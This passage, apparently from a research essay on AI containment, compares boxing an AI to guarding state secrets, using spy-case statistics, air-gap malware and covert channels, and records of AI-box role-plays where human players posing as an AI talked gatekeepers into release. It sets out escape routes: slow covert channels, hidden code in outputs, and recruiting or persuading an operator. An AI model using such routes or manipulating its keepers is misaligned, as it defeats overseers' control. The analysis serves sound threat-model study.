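Herbig is encouraged by a decline in long spying careers. Among people who began before 1980, 37 percent spied for five years or more, compared with 26 percent of those who began in the 1980s and 18 percent of those who began later. Part of this decline must be an artefact, because the count ended in 2015 and could not include someone who began in 2005 and went on to spy for twenty years.

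The change between editions also suggests that long spying careers come to light late. The total grew by 59 people, and the number who had spied for at least five years grew by 24. The definition of a spy also became broader between the editions, so the counts aren't fully comparable.

### A rough yearly rate

About 3.2 million Americans held clearances at the end of 1987, according to *Information Security* (1989), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. The Moynihan Commission on government secrecy gives a similar figure for 1993. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink* reports a peak of 5.1 million in 2013 and a fall to 4.2 million by 2015.

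Herbig's data include 37 people who held a clearance when they began spying between 1990 and 2015, or about 1.4 a year. If the cleared population averaged 4 million, about one clearance holder in 2.8 million became a known spy each year. In the 1980s, when 50 clearance holders began spying, the rate was closer to one in 700,000.

The denominator is uncertain because many people with a clearance have no access to secrets. ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) reports that 4.2 million people were eligible for access in October 2019 but only 2.9 million had it. Counting only those with access would raise the rate by about 44 percent. The gap has since widened in the defence workforce, where ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, puts the eligible population at roughly 5.5 million in early fiscal 2026 and the number with access at 2.2 to 2.4 million.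 The official statistics are also poor. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), from the congressional auditor GAO, found that 63 percent of the clearance statistics it checked were inaccurate or incomplete, although many of these concerned processing times.

The bigger problem is that the numerator omits every spy the public doesn't know about. Herbig and Wiskoff point out that some identified spies remain classified, that the government chose not to prosecute others in order to keep secrets out of court, and that nobody can count those who were never identified or are still at work. Policy changes also distort the trend. Herbig and Wiskoff think the number of public cases tripled in the 1980s partly because of new laws and a greater willingness to prosecute from the mid-to-late 1970s.

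Some cases become public decades after the spying began. Cuba recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, when she was a graduate student, and she later worked for several US agencies. Prosecutors indicted her in 2004, but the public learned of it only in 2013. The 2002 edition includes 64 people who began spying in the 1980s, and the 2017 edition includes 74.

One in 2.8 million is therefore a lower bound. If the database had missed nine of every ten spies, the true rate would be one in 280,000, which is still very low. But no one knows how many spies it has missed, and those probably include the most careful ones.

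### Slow spies and bulk leakers

A rate also gives every case equal weight, although one person can do far more damage than the next fifty. In the worst American losses, either trusted people passed secrets to a foreign government for years, or people with wide access to computer systems copied huge numbers of files in a short time.

| Person | Position | Time or volume | How the loss came to light |
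|---|---|---|---|
| John Walker | Navy radioman | 17 to 20 years | His former wife told the FBI |
| Aldrich Ames | CIA officer | Almost 9 years | The CIA's Soviet agents began to disappear |
| Robert Hanssen | FBI agent | 21 years, with breaks | The FBI bought a file from a Russian source |
| Ana Montes | Defense Intelligence Agency analyst | 17 years | Investigators matched her to clues about an unknown Cuban agent |
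| Chelsea Manning | Army intelligence analyst | More than 700,000 documents | A hacker she confided in told the authorities |
| Edward Snowden | NSA contractor and administrator | About 1.5 million files, by an official estimate | He fled, and newspapers began publishing |
| Joshua Schulte (the "Vault 7" files) | CIA programmer | Between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes | WikiLeaks announced it 11 months later |
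| Jack Teixeira | Air National Guard computer technician | Hundreds of documents | They spread from an online chat group |

No internal alarm stopped any of these people in the act. This is partly a selection effect, since spies stopped by an alarm on their first day don't become famous. But each agency had judged the person trustworthy, and several had received warnings.

Ames began selling the names of the CIA's Soviet agents in 1985, and at least ten of them were executed. The CIA knew it was losing agents, but the FBI didn't arrest Ames until 1994. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported that he drank heavily, paid $540,000 in cash for a house, and passed two polygraph tests while he was spying. Ames worked in counterintelligence against the Soviet Union, so he met the need-to-know requirement for the names he sold.

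Hanssen also worked in counterintelligence, and he searched the FBI's case database for his own name to see whether anyone suspected him. The Justice Department's Inspector General concluded in 2003 that he had escaped detection because of the Bureau's weak internal security, not because he was especially clever. The FBI had spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer instead.

Cuban intelligence gave Montes practice polygraphs before she became the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on Cuba. She avoided taking papers home and instead memorised what she needed. Walter Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst who spied for Cuba with his wife for 30 years, used a similar method. He memorised material or took notes at work, and his wife typed it all up. She sometimes handed it over by swapping trolleys with a Cuban agent in a supermarket. Herbig and Wiskoff had already counted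 at least six Americans who kept their clearances after going through security screening while spying.

Bulk leakers work much faster, and many of them intend to publish, so their employers eventually find out, though often only once the secrets are public. The CIA's task force on the Vault 7 theft, which exposed the agency's hacking tools, acknowledged that the agency might still not have known about the theft if a foreign state had taken the files and kept quiet.

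The Air Force Inspector General found that people in Teixeira's unit had seen him taking notes on classified material and looking at intelligence unrelated to his job. Some didn't report all they knew to security officials because they feared an overreaction. The failure resembles the skipped bed checks at Clinton prison, except that Teixeira's colleagues saw the problem and decided to handle it gently.

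A recent prosecution shows the system responding faster, though not fast enough to keep the documents secret. On 17 October 2024, Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst, printed two Top Secret documents about Israel's plans to strike Iran, and they were on social media the next day. The FBI arrested him in Cambodia within four weeks, and in June 2025 a court sentenced him to 37 months in prison.

In May 2025 the FBI arrested Nathan Laatsch, a computer specialist in the part of the Defense Intelligence Agency that looks for insider threats. According to the charges, he offered secrets to a friendly foreign government that had not approached him, copied classified material by hand at his desk, and left a thumb drive in a park for an undercover agent.

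### Where compartments held and where they didn't

Compartments can limit the damage even when they fail to prevent a leak. After the losses of 1985 and 1986, the CIA restricted knowledge of its new Soviet cases to a handful of people, and those cases survived for some time. Ames still worked at the agency but was not one of the people with access. None of the diplomatic cables that Manning released was classified above Secret, because the network she used did not carry Top Secret material. The Vault 7 task force had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks had not obtained a better-protected archive of finished hacking tools.

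Below those limits, the barriers were often weak or absent. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies came under pressure to share information, because each had held clues that the others lacked. The State Department made its cables available on a military network, so Manning, an analyst in Baghdad, could read a cable from the embassy in Iceland that she had no need to see. She collected a quarter of a million cables without having to break into a compartment.

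Sharing has a purpose, because intelligence that nobody can combine is of little use, much as an AI with no output would be. But every additional reader is another possible source of leaks, and a network that gives every reader access to everything makes any single leak much larger.

The task force found that most of the CIA's sensitive hacking tools were not compartmented, that users shared administrator passwords, and that removable drives had no effective controls. The CIA unit had concentrated on building tools and neglected its own security. Babcock and colleagues worried that AI researchers would also put convenience before security.

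System administrators are harder to guard against because they need wide access to do their jobs. An administrator may have no reason to read any file on a server and still be able to copy all of them. Snowden worked as an administrator. The NSA also told Congress that a colleague had typed his own password into Snowden's computer at Snowden's request, and that Snowden had captured it. Snowden has denied stealing passwords or tricking his colleagues. Access controls do little to stop a thief who runs them or who gets access through a helpful colleague.

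After Snowden's leaks, the NSA planned a series of security measures, and the Pentagon's Inspector General later audited seven of them (Government Executive, 2017). The NSA had implemented four, including two-person access to data centres and machine rooms, although auditors found that staff had not consistently secured server racks. It had not fully introduced technology to monitor privileged users, and it had not effectively reduced the number of those users or the number of people authorised to transfer data.

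The unfinished measures would have interfered most with daily work. An AI laboratory would also need them most, because the engineers who maintain its servers may be able to copy the model weights no matter how carefully the company restricts what the AI can say.

Two keepers under a two-person rule don't turn independently, because one can recruit the other. Walker recruited a friend, his brother and his son. If each keeper has one chance in 2.8 million of turning in a given year, assuming independence gives a chance of about one in eight trillion that both turn in the same year, which is far too low. A two-person rule protects secrets much better if managers pair people who barely know each other, and if the second person actually checks what the first is doing.

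### What can't be undone

Nobody can recapture a leaked secret the way police recapture an escaped prisoner. The Navy could replace the cipher keys that Walker gave the Soviet Union, but it couldn't make Soviet intelligence forget the messages it had already read. The CIA couldn't bring back the agents who were executed after Ames betrayed them.

An agency can reduce the future value of a leak by changing keys and passwords and withdrawing exposed agents. A company whose model weights were stolen would have fewer remedies. Neither changing every password nor training a better model would disable the stolen copy. A box that protects weights therefore needs to prevent theft, and a record built largely from spies who were eventually caught gives little reassurance that it can.

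### Why the keepers turned

Herbig coded a main motive for all 209 people. It was money for 102 of them and loyalty to another country or cause for 52. Another 27 were disgruntled, usually about work, and 19 wanted to help or please someone. Only five acted mainly because someone coerced them, and all five began before 1980. Herbig judged these motives from public sources, and spies tend to describe their own motives favorably. Still, the motives give little sign that these people were argued into spying.

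Personal troubles are of little use for predicting who will spy. Herbig and Wiskoff found that about a quarter of the spies had a personal crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in the months before they began spying. Four-fifths had shown some behaviour that the security rules treat as a concern. But many loyal employees also drink, divorce and fall into debt, so a manager who removed everyone with such problems would lose many loyal people for each spy.

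Some people trusted with secrets did give them up because of another person's influence. Benjamin Bishop, a 59-year-old defence contractor in Hawaii, began an affair with a 27-year-old Chinese student and gave her classified information in answer to her questions. He disguised her name as a man's on his security forms. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, sold secrets to a friend who had paid for his gambling in Las Vegas and hinted at a lucrative job. Bergersen believed the information was going to Taiwan, but it was going to mainland China. As in the corruption of prison staff, favours and affection mattered more than argument.

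Recruits were also much more likely to succeed than volunteers. In the 2002 edition, 51 of 54 recruits passed information, compared with 58 of 94 volunteers. Herbig and Wiskoff attribute this partly to recruiters taking time to assess people and choosing those who both need money and have access to valuable secrets. An AI trying to get out of a box would resemble such a recruiter more than a document in a safe, because it could choose which keeper to try to persuade.

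The database leaves out people who refused a recruiter or reported him, and there may be many of them, so the 94 percent figure doesn't measure how often recruitment attempts work. Convictions of English prison officers over relationships with inmates ran at about 0.7 per 1,000 officers in 2025, some 2,000 times the known American rate of spying per clearance holder. The offences and the odds of being caught are too different for that ratio to mean much by itself. But unlike most clearance holders, prison officers spend their working days among people who want something from them.

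## How have air-gapped networks been crossed?

Some people who betrayed secrets carried them out on thumb drives. Spies have also used thumb drives to get hostile software into networks with no outside connection, and to bring stolen files out. These attacks resemble AI boxing more than a spy's career does, because a program carries out much of the attack from behind the barrier. But people outside the barrier wrote the program and sent it in.

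### What an air gap removes and what it leaves

An air gap removes the direct connection between a network and the outside, so a hacker in another country can't probe the network for weaknesses, and hostile software inside it can't simply send files out. Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms* explains that information gets on or off such a network only if someone carries it by hand.

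Somebody nearly always has to carry data across the air gap, because users need documents and software needs updates. *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) reviews the openings this leaves. Attackers can infect a portable drive, tamper with hardware or software at the supplier, or trick an employee into helping them. A technician can also accidentally expose part of the network by misconfiguring a firewall.

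Updates are a particular problem. In Dark Reading's *USB Devices the Common Denominator in All Attacks on Air-Gapped Systems*, Alexis Dorais-Joncas of the security company ESET describes an administrator who downloads an installer on a connected computer, unaware that attackers control the computer. He copies the installer to a USB drive and infects each isolated machine he updates. If he didn't install updates, the machines would keep their old flaws, and many of the attacks that Dorais-Joncas studied used flaws that already had a fix.

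Maintenance staff and other insiders can cross the gap whenever their work requires it. In November 2026 the head of the Indian Air Force, Air Chief Marshal Ashutosh Dixit, said that adversaries were turning to insiders because his service's networks were air-gapped.

Computers also give off radio waves, heat, sound and light. In 1943 a researcher at Bell Labs noticed that an oscilloscope across the room jumped whenever a military cipher machine scrambled a letter. According to the Hindustan Times, Bell's engineers then listened to a working army cipher centre from across a street, about 80 feet away, and recovered about three-quarters of its messages within hours. Nobody had tampered with the machines. American agencies still build their most secret rooms to block such emissions.

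### Seventeen toolkits

The best count of attacks on air-gapped networks comes from ESET (2021), which reviewed every publicly known set of malware built to cross an air gap. It found 17 over about 15 years. All of them were built for espionage, attacked Windows computers, and used USB drives to move data across the gap. ESET classes every group behind them as an "advanced persistent threat", meaning a skilled, well-funded attacker that usually works for a state or with its support.

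ESET is more certain about the type of attacker than about which groups were responsible. SecurityWeek's *17 Malware Frameworks Target Air-Gapped Systems for Espionage* lists several toolkits that investigators have tied to particular groups and several, including Stuxnet, whose authorship is less certain.

Most of the toolkits need a connected computer near the isolated network. The attackers infect that computer, often by email, and wait for someone to plug in a drive. The software copies itself to the drive, and an employee unknowingly carries it to the isolated network. There it collects files and hides them on the drive. When the drive returns to the connected computer, the software sends the files to the attackers. In rarer cases there is no connected computer, and all the evidence suggests that a collaborator on site brings the drive in and takes it away again.

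About half the toolkits could only send data out, so the attackers had to decide in advance what the software should look for and couldn't correct it afterwards. Most of the rest accepted only a few simple commands.

ESET counted a toolkit only if it had an offline way of passing data between the isolated system and the attacker, in one direction or both. This rule excludes an employee who copies files for himself, a worm that reaches an isolated network by accident and can't send data back, and an intruder who finds a forgotten cable. The rule doesn't require a USB drive, so the definition alone doesn't explain why all 17 toolkits used one.

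It may partly reflect how investigators find these toolkits. ESET and its competitors discover new attacks mostly through reports from their products on customers' computers, and isolated computers don't send any. Investigators have a fair chance of finding a toolkit that also infects connected machines, but one that an agent carries in and out by hand could stay hidden indefinitely.

This blind spot might be large. Investigators have never found three of the 17 toolkits on a victim's computer, and the public knows of them only from the Vault 7 documents stolen from the CIA. An older toolkit, USBStealer, dates from 2005, but nobody described it publicly until 2014.

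There is no base rate comparable to the one for English prisons, because nobody knows how many air-gapped networks exist, how often attackers have tried to cross into them, or how often they succeeded without anyone noticing. The count of 17 tools is a minimum, and any one of them may have been used against many networks or none.

### From the Pentagon to an embassy in Belarus

In 2008 a worm named Agent.btz got into the US military's classified networks. *xLED* (Guri, Zadov and colleagues, 2017) cites reports that a foreign intelligence agency had supplied infected thumb drives to shops near NATO's headquarters in Kabul. Someone plugged one into a laptop attached to US Central Command, and the worm spread to both classified and unclassified networks. The Pentagon spent nearly a year removing it, according to a presentation from Ben-Gurion University, and banned flash drives from its computers.

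Stuxnet, which security researchers found in 2010, also travelled on USB drives, and it used a flaw in Windows that let it run without anyone opening a file. It reached the Iranian uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and destroyed many centrifuges. Most experts believe the United States and Israel were behind it. The worm carried its sabotage instructions with it, so it could work without a connection to its makers. A program that escaped from a box might not need one either.

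Crossing an air gap can require a lot of unwitting help, as a more recent case shows. In 2024, ESET reported on the group GoldenJackal, which had attacked isolated computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019, and then a government organisation in an EU country between May 2022 and March 2024. ESET did not recover every component, so it inferred parts of its account. In the embassy attack, an infected drive probably showed what looked like an ordinary folder, and someone on the isolated side opened it. As people moved the drive between computers, it carried a description of the isolated computer to a connected one, brought back programs chosen for the isolated computer, and then carried out stolen files.

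That makes at least four crossings, each by someone who presumably thought he was just moving his own files. Only the first required the person to open anything. Checking the drive at any of the four could have interrupted the attack, just as one proper bed check would have stopped the escape from Clinton prison.

GoldenJackal built two separate toolkits for air-gapped targets within five years, which ESET considers unusual. The first was already in use two years before ESET published its count of the 17 publicly known toolkits, so that count missed at least one.

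Newer cases follow the same pattern, but with weaker evidence that anyone crossed a gap. In August 2025 researchers at IBM found a USB worm, SnakeDisk, which they attribute to a group aligned with China. IBM's *Hive0154, aka Mustang Panda, drops updated Toneshell backdoor* reports that the worm runs only on devices with Thai internet addresses. The company suggests that the group may be after isolated government systems. This is a guess based on the worm's design, because checking a public internet address requires a connection that an air-gapped machine lacks.

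*APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a North Korean toolkit that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025. One component turns USB drives into a two-way relay for commands and stolen data. Another hides the owner's files and replaces them with shortcuts of the same names, which infect a new computer when opened there. The software was clearly built for air-gapped networks, but Park doesn't identify one that it breached.

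The longest intrusion made public in 2026 did not require a drive. Sygnia, a company that investigates breaches, found a group it links to China inside a network segment with no direct internet connection, with traces going back to 2016. The attackers first took over servers facing the internet, then moved through the organisation's internal systems to the segment (Mitchell, 2026, *Sygnia uncovers Velvet Ant breach dating back to 2016*). They altered the programs that check passwords, so their visits looked like normal administration. The Hacker News (2026) reports that they stayed for close to a decade.

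The owners had removed the segment's last direct link to the internet, but a chain of other computers still connected it, so it was not air-gapped. Some of the AI sandboxes that failed in 2026 were not fully cut off either. The segment's partial isolation also hindered the defenders, who couldn't download clean software to the infected machines and had to rehearse the repairs in a laboratory first.

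### Sound, heat, light and radio

Academic researchers have spent years studying more exotic ways to cross an air gap. They assume that hostile software is already on the isolated computer and study how it could signal to a nearby receiver. These are covert channels like those Lampson described in 1973, except that the signal passes through the room instead of through a shared machine.

In the slowest method, one computer works hard and warms up, and a sensor in the computer beside it registers the change. *LED-it-GO* (2017) puts the speed at 1 to 8 bits per hour over 40 centimetres. Sound is faster. *AiR-ViBeR* (2020) describes a 2013 experiment in which two laptops 19 metres apart exchanged 20 bits per second at pitches people can't hear. If a computer has no speakers, software can send about a quarter of a bit per second by varying the speed of its cooling fan.

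Light is among the fastest channels, but the receiver needs a line of sight. *LED-it-GO* reached 4,000 bits per second by flickering a hard drive's activity light too quickly for people to notice. Guri and colleagues got more than 1,000 bits per second from a single light on a network router.

Estimates of radio data rates vary a good deal. Guri and colleagues report 4,800 bits per second for USBee, which makes a computer's USB connection emit radio signals, while *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, October 2026) puts the same channel at 160 to 640. *SPECTER* also adds a new channel, in which software switches a USB device on and off. If the device is a charging phone, an app on the phone can read the pattern at 0.2 to 0.25 bits per second. If it is a mouse, an observer watching its light can read the pattern at 1 bit per second. Choi, Jung and Yoon also picked up the switching by radio, but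 only with an antenna touching the cable.

Researchers keep finding new receivers as well, and *SmartAttack* (2025) uses a smartwatch.

In 2021 ESET said that none of these techniques had appeared in a publicly disclosed attack. That still seems true in late 2026. GoldenJackal and the North Korean group both relied on USB drives, and the use of heat, sound and light remains confined to laboratory research. Security researchers did say in 2013 that they had found malware, nicknamed BadBios, that passed messages between isolated laptops by ultrasound, but ESET knew of no such report that had passed peer review.

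Governments may know more about crossing air gaps than they publish. IBTimes UK's *New covert malware uses USB drives to jump airgaps* compares the USBee malware with an earlier USB device that the NSA developed to retrieve data and that needed special hardware. The NSA presumably intended to use the device.

Guri thinks the laboratory channels justify additional protection, such as shielding and soundproofing, while ESET wants organisations to deal with infected drives first, because the known attacks used them. Against human spies, ESET is probably right. Spies have little reason to send data by flickering a light at a hidden camera when employees are already carrying gigabytes across the gap on infected drives. They would have more reason to do so if a laboratory banned drives.

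### What a slow channel can carry

The time needed to send a message is its size in bits divided by the channel's rate in bits per second. At 8 bits per character, a 1,000-character message is 8,000 bits. Sending it at 1 bit per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it at 1 bit per second would take about 250,000 years.

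The same calculation for other channels gives the following times. The last row assumes someone carries a full 64-gigabyte drive out of the building once a day.

| Channel | Rate | 1,000-character message | 1 terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 8 bits per hour | 6 weeks | 114 million years |
| USB device switched on and off | 1 bit per second | 2.2 hours | 250,000 years |
| Ultrasound between laptops | 20 bits per second | 7 minutes | 13,000 years |
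| Hard-drive light | 4,000 bits per second | 2 seconds | 63 years |
| Drive carried out daily | about 6 million bits per second on average | one trip | 16 days |

A narrow channel can therefore carry a message far more easily than it can leak the weights. The hard-drive light would still need decades of uninterrupted signalling to leak the model, and its owners would probably have replaced the model long before then. Even if a thief could compress the weights to an eighth of their size, the 1-bit channel would take more than 30,000 years.

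Aslow channel can still leak short secrets. Choi and colleagues say their channel is too slow for bulk data but suits passwords and encryption keys. At 1 bit per second, a 256-bit key would take a little over four minutes. A 1,000-character message is also long enough to hold an offer to a foreign government, or instructions for getting at the weights by a faster route.

How well the weights are protected depends on the total rate at which data leaves the box. A thousand router lights, each sending 1,000 bits per second, would leak a terabyte in about three months if a camera could read them all at once. The AI's intended output counts too. An AI that shows one operator 100 characters a second sends 800 bits per second, and would need more than 300 years to send a terabyte of weights. If it served 10,000 users at that speed, and somebody collected and reassembled all the output, it would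 need 12 days. A laboratory that relies on slow output to protect the weights therefore has to cap the total amount of data leaving the box, which it can't do while running the model as a popular public service.

### An attacker that starts inside

Nearly all publicly known attacks on air-gapped networks were planned from outside. Much of the effort went into getting hostile software onto an isolated machine, and once there, the software mostly followed a fixed list of tasks. A boxed AI would already be on the machine and could change its plans as it went, which about half of the 17 toolkits ESET examined could not do.

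Starting inside an air-gapped network doesn't give an AI full control of the computer. Choi and colleagues' channel requires administrator privileges, and their study doesn't cover how an attacker would get them. Withholding those privileges from the AI would block that channel until the AI found a flaw that gave it them.

To keep attackers out of isolated machines, ESET recommends disabling USB ports, cleaning drives before they are plugged in, and stopping files on them from running. A laboratory boxing an AI would have to be at least as careful with drives coming out, because the AI could hide hostile code in the results it was asked to produce. If that code ran on a connected computer, it would have crossed the gap in the opposite direction from Stuxnet.

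However, the spies in these cases all had help outside the network, such as a server to receive the files, an infected computer nearby or a collaborator carrying a drive. Covert channels also need a nearby receiver set up to detect the signal. A boxed AI may have neither, so a signal it sent, such as a flickering light, might never be recorded.

That would change if a foreign intelligence service wanted the AI's help, or if another copy of the model were already running elsewhere and could work out what signals to expect. Otherwise, the AI would first have to find a helper, and the easiest person for it to reach would be the operator reading its answers.

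## What did the AI-box role-plays show?

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, tried to find out whether an AI could talk its operator into releasing it. He played the AI, and a volunteer played the operator, called the gatekeeper. They typed to each other in a private chat channel for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper decided whether to let him out. Yudkowsky ran the role-play twice that year with different gatekeepers, and both released him.

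*AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes the argument that led to the role-plays. Someone would propose keeping an AI in sealed hardware, with one channel to its programmers, until it convinced them that it was safe. Yudkowsky would answer that a mind faster and better than a human one could probably take over a person's mind through a text terminal. The other person would reply that nothing it said could change his decision, because he could always say no.

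When a sceptic asked what the game could prove, Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, said it was meant to show that people who think no argument could persuade them to let the AI out are wrong. If a human player can persuade them, their inability to imagine such an argument doesn't protect them from a cleverer player.

### The rules

Yudkowsky lets the AI player lie, plead and make threats within the story, but not offer or threaten anything in the real world. The one exception is a payment to the gatekeeper if he keeps the AI boxed, which was $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time, but he can resist however he likes, including by using bad logic, flatly refusing or dropping out of character. Only a knowing and voluntary release counts, so the AI player can't win by tricking him into typing the words that release the AI.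 Neither player may reveal what they said unless both agree.

Other rules help the AI player. The gatekeeper has sole authority to release the AI and can't consult friends or a committee. If he demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say it has provided one, and both players must treat the cure as real. If he asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed. The AI player also decides the results of any test of the AI.

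Timwi (2011), in *About the AI-Box experiment*, objected that an AI player who can produce a cure by declaring it could also declare a text that compels the gatekeeper to open the box. A commenter replied that the AI should get only what both players agree it could produce, and a gatekeeper who doubts that such a text is possible wouldn't agree. The gatekeeper also decides disputes about the rules.

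Yudkowsky wrote most of this down after the first two games. Before those games, the players had agreed only on secrecy and the minimum time. He says he followed the AI player's restrictions in both.

### The games on record

Yudkowsky later played three more games, against people who offered him up to $5,000 if he got out. According to *AI-box experiment*, a wiki article hostile to him, he won the first, lost the next two and then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

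Other people also played the game. Tuxedage, a LessWrong user, played as the AI six times in 2013 and won three of the games. pinkgothic (2015), in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, reported a win and published the log. Datawitch (2024), in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, described losing to a housemate called Ra.

| Date | AI player | Gatekeeper | Stake | Outcome |
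|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | $10 | Released |
| July 2002 | Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | $20 | Released |
| After July 2002 | Yudkowsky | Carl Shulman | Up to $5,000 | Released |
| After July 2002 | Yudkowsky | Russell Wallace | Up to $5,000 | Held |
| After July 2002 | Yudkowsky | D. Alex | Up to $5,000 | Held |
| By January 2013 | Tuxedage | A LessWrong user | No figure | Held |
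| By September 2013 | Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | No figure | Held |
| By September 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | No figure | Released |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | $300 to play, $750 if released | Held |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | $300 to play, $750 if released | Held |
| Late 2013 (two games) | Tuxedage | At least one anonymous | No figure | Released both times |
| 2015 | pinkgothic | Tarwedge | None | Released |
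| 2015 or later | Double | DaemonicSigil | None | Held; the AI player gave up |
| 2013 or later | A LessWrong user | Anonymous | No figure | Held |
| 2024 | Ra | Datawitch | None | Released |

The AI player won eight of these 16 games. The list includes only games that somebody chose to write about, so this win rate is not an estimate of how often gatekeepers fail.

It also leaves out the largest series, 26 games run by Justin Corwin. Unlike Yudkowsky, Corwin set no time limit and approached his gatekeepers instead of waiting for volunteers, according to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)* reports that he got people to release him. A commenter on one of Tuxedage's posts recalled what sounds like the same series, in which everyone let the AI out except a fundamentalist Christian who considered AI research immoral. But the commenter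 called this memory "extremely fallible", so we can't use it to score the series.

### Why not just keep saying no?

The gatekeeper's position looks unbeatable because he only needs to hold out until the time is up. He doesn't have to win the argument or even follow it. *AI-box experiment* compares the AI player's task to convincing a two-year-old that he doesn't want a cookie, where greater intelligence is not much help.

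Refusal works when gatekeepers stick to it. In one game, Double, who played the AI, claimed to have written a program that would send the gatekeeper, DaemonicSigil, the most disgusting text on the internet, line by line, for two and a half hours. Double said the only way to stop it was to let the AI out. DaemonicSigil replied "Acknowledged." There was no program, and Double eventually forfeited.

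But some gatekeepers who planned to refuse have lost. Datawitch knew before starting that a gatekeeper could break character and keep saying no, and thought losing was impossible, but released the AI after about four hours. Another gatekeeper, playing against pinkgothic, said he meant to keep the AI in by any means and gave it a 0 percent chance of getting out. He lost, although pinkgothic claimed no skill at persuasion and had expected to lose.

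Part of the difficulty is that the gatekeeper has to keep talking, and few people can talk for hours without becoming interested. The anonymous gatekeeper who beat Tuxedage in September 2013 had planned to steer the conversation towards things he wouldn't take seriously. This worked for a long time, until Tuxedage made him care about the discussion, using a tactic neither of them has described. The gatekeeper recognised it just in time, and thought there was a large chance he would have given in if he hadn't read Tuxedage's posts about earlier games.

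Tuxedage had also made refusal harder by changing the rules. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, he objected that Yudkowsky's rules let a gatekeeper type "k" after every message without reading it, or look at Facebook throughout. He banned both, and pinkgothic used his version. So some of the gatekeepers who lost had agreed in advance to listen, which a real gatekeeper would not have to do.

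A laboratory gains little from a keeper who would refuse to release the AI no matter what he heard, because it could remove the release button and do without him. Yudkowsky was attacking the proposal to keep the AI boxed until it convinced people that it was safe, which requires someone who is open to persuasion.

### Inside two of the wins

pinkgothic's game is one of the few with a public log, although part of it is missing and the players reconstructed that part from memory. In the story, the gatekeeper headed the project that had built the AI, and his staff trusted him to judge whether it was a threat. pinkgothic played a friendly AI that badly wanted to leave its box, and prepared by drafting arguments the day before and by playing from inside a closet.

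The gatekeeper controlled the conversation for about two of the two and a half hours, asking one question after another. pinkgothic struggled to get a word in, but later decided that this had helped. Playing his part so actively had made the gatekeeper invested in it, so it was harder for him to step outside the story and refuse.

One commenter concluded that a boxed AI wouldn't need to be superintelligent to get out, because somebody would eventually release it if it convinced people it was sentient and didn't seem evil. But he said he would never have done what this gatekeeper did.

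Yudkowsky had wanted to avoid that reaction. In July 2002, he explained that he kept his transcripts secret so that people couldn't read them and decide that they wouldn't have been convinced. His concern is fair, since an AI player who fails with one approach can try another. However, the anonymous gatekeeper's narrow win suggests that secrecy has a drawback, because knowing the tactics helped him resist them. A laboratory training its keepers would want as many transcripts as it could get.

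Before releasing Tuxedage, SoundLogic had been unable to imagine an argument that would work. Asked later whether the release had been the right decision, SoundLogic said no, after a fair bit of thought, and said the game had made them temporarily want to let the AI out. That temporary desire might be enough to free a boxed AI if the release took effect at once. If the release took effect only after a week, during which the keeper could cancel it, SoundLogic might well have kept the AI in. Yudkowsky's rules prevent this defence by letting the AI player skip the week.

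### What kind of evidence is this?

Yudkowsky calls his results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which is accurate.

The players were not typical of the people who might guard an AI. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine losing. That was a reasonable way to try to prove them wrong, but it can't show how often trained keepers would fail. Tuxedage chose the gatekeepers who bid the most to play him. Most of the known players also came from a small community that prides itself on taking strange arguments seriously, and one commenter wondered whether they were releasing the AI for that reason.

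The AI players were also self-selected. Yudkowsky and Tuxedage put great effort into their games, and people who expect to play the AI badly rarely volunteer. This selection makes the games a poor guide to how well an average person would do, but more relevant to boxing, because a capable AI might be at least as good as these players.

Selective reporting probably distorts the record more. Yudkowsky's page on the game still lists only the two wins of 2002. In the comments on Datawitch's account, several people said they had won easily as gatekeepers, and one of them suggested that such wins go unreported because nobody finds them surprising.

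Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose that people had played 200 games and the AI player had won only 5 percent of them. If people reported all ten releases but only one in twenty of the refusals, the public record would contain ten releases and nine or ten refusals. The AI player would appear to win about half the time, as in the 16 games above.

Secrecy makes it hard to tell why a gatekeeper gave in. He may have been persuaded that the AI in the story deserved release, or that reporting a release would make the public take AI risk more seriously, which *AI-box experiment* calls the "meta-experiment argument". Only the first reason is evidence about AI boxing, because a keeper guarding a real AI could hardly think that releasing it would be a useful way to warn the public. Yudkowsky has said that he used no bribe and no clever trick and "just did it the hard way", but the only evidence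 for this is his word and the gatekeepers'.

Third parties have checked a few games. Someone read the log of Tuxedage's win over SoundLogic and confirmed that the players had followed the rules, and Alexei did the same for the anonymous game. These checks make it unlikely that the games were made up. A commenter on Datawitch's account suggested a further check, in which a trusted reader would see the transcript and report only whether the AI player had bribed the gatekeeper or the gatekeeper had given in to publicise AI safety.

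The danger in the game is also fictional, so a gatekeeper who releases the AI loses only a little money or pride. Carl Shulman, who released Yudkowsky in the first of the high-stakes games, had set out to be indifferent to the money. He later said he didn't think Yudkowsky could beat anyone who had a meaningful reason outside the game to hold out.

Yudkowsky's results fit that view, since he won both low-stakes games but only one of the three high-stakes ones. With so few games, though, the pattern could easily be luck. If he was going to lose two of the five games regardless of the stakes, both losses would fall among the three high-stakes games 30 percent of the time. His opponents had also changed. By his account, the people offering thousands of dollars seemed more curious than convinced that no AI could persuade them.

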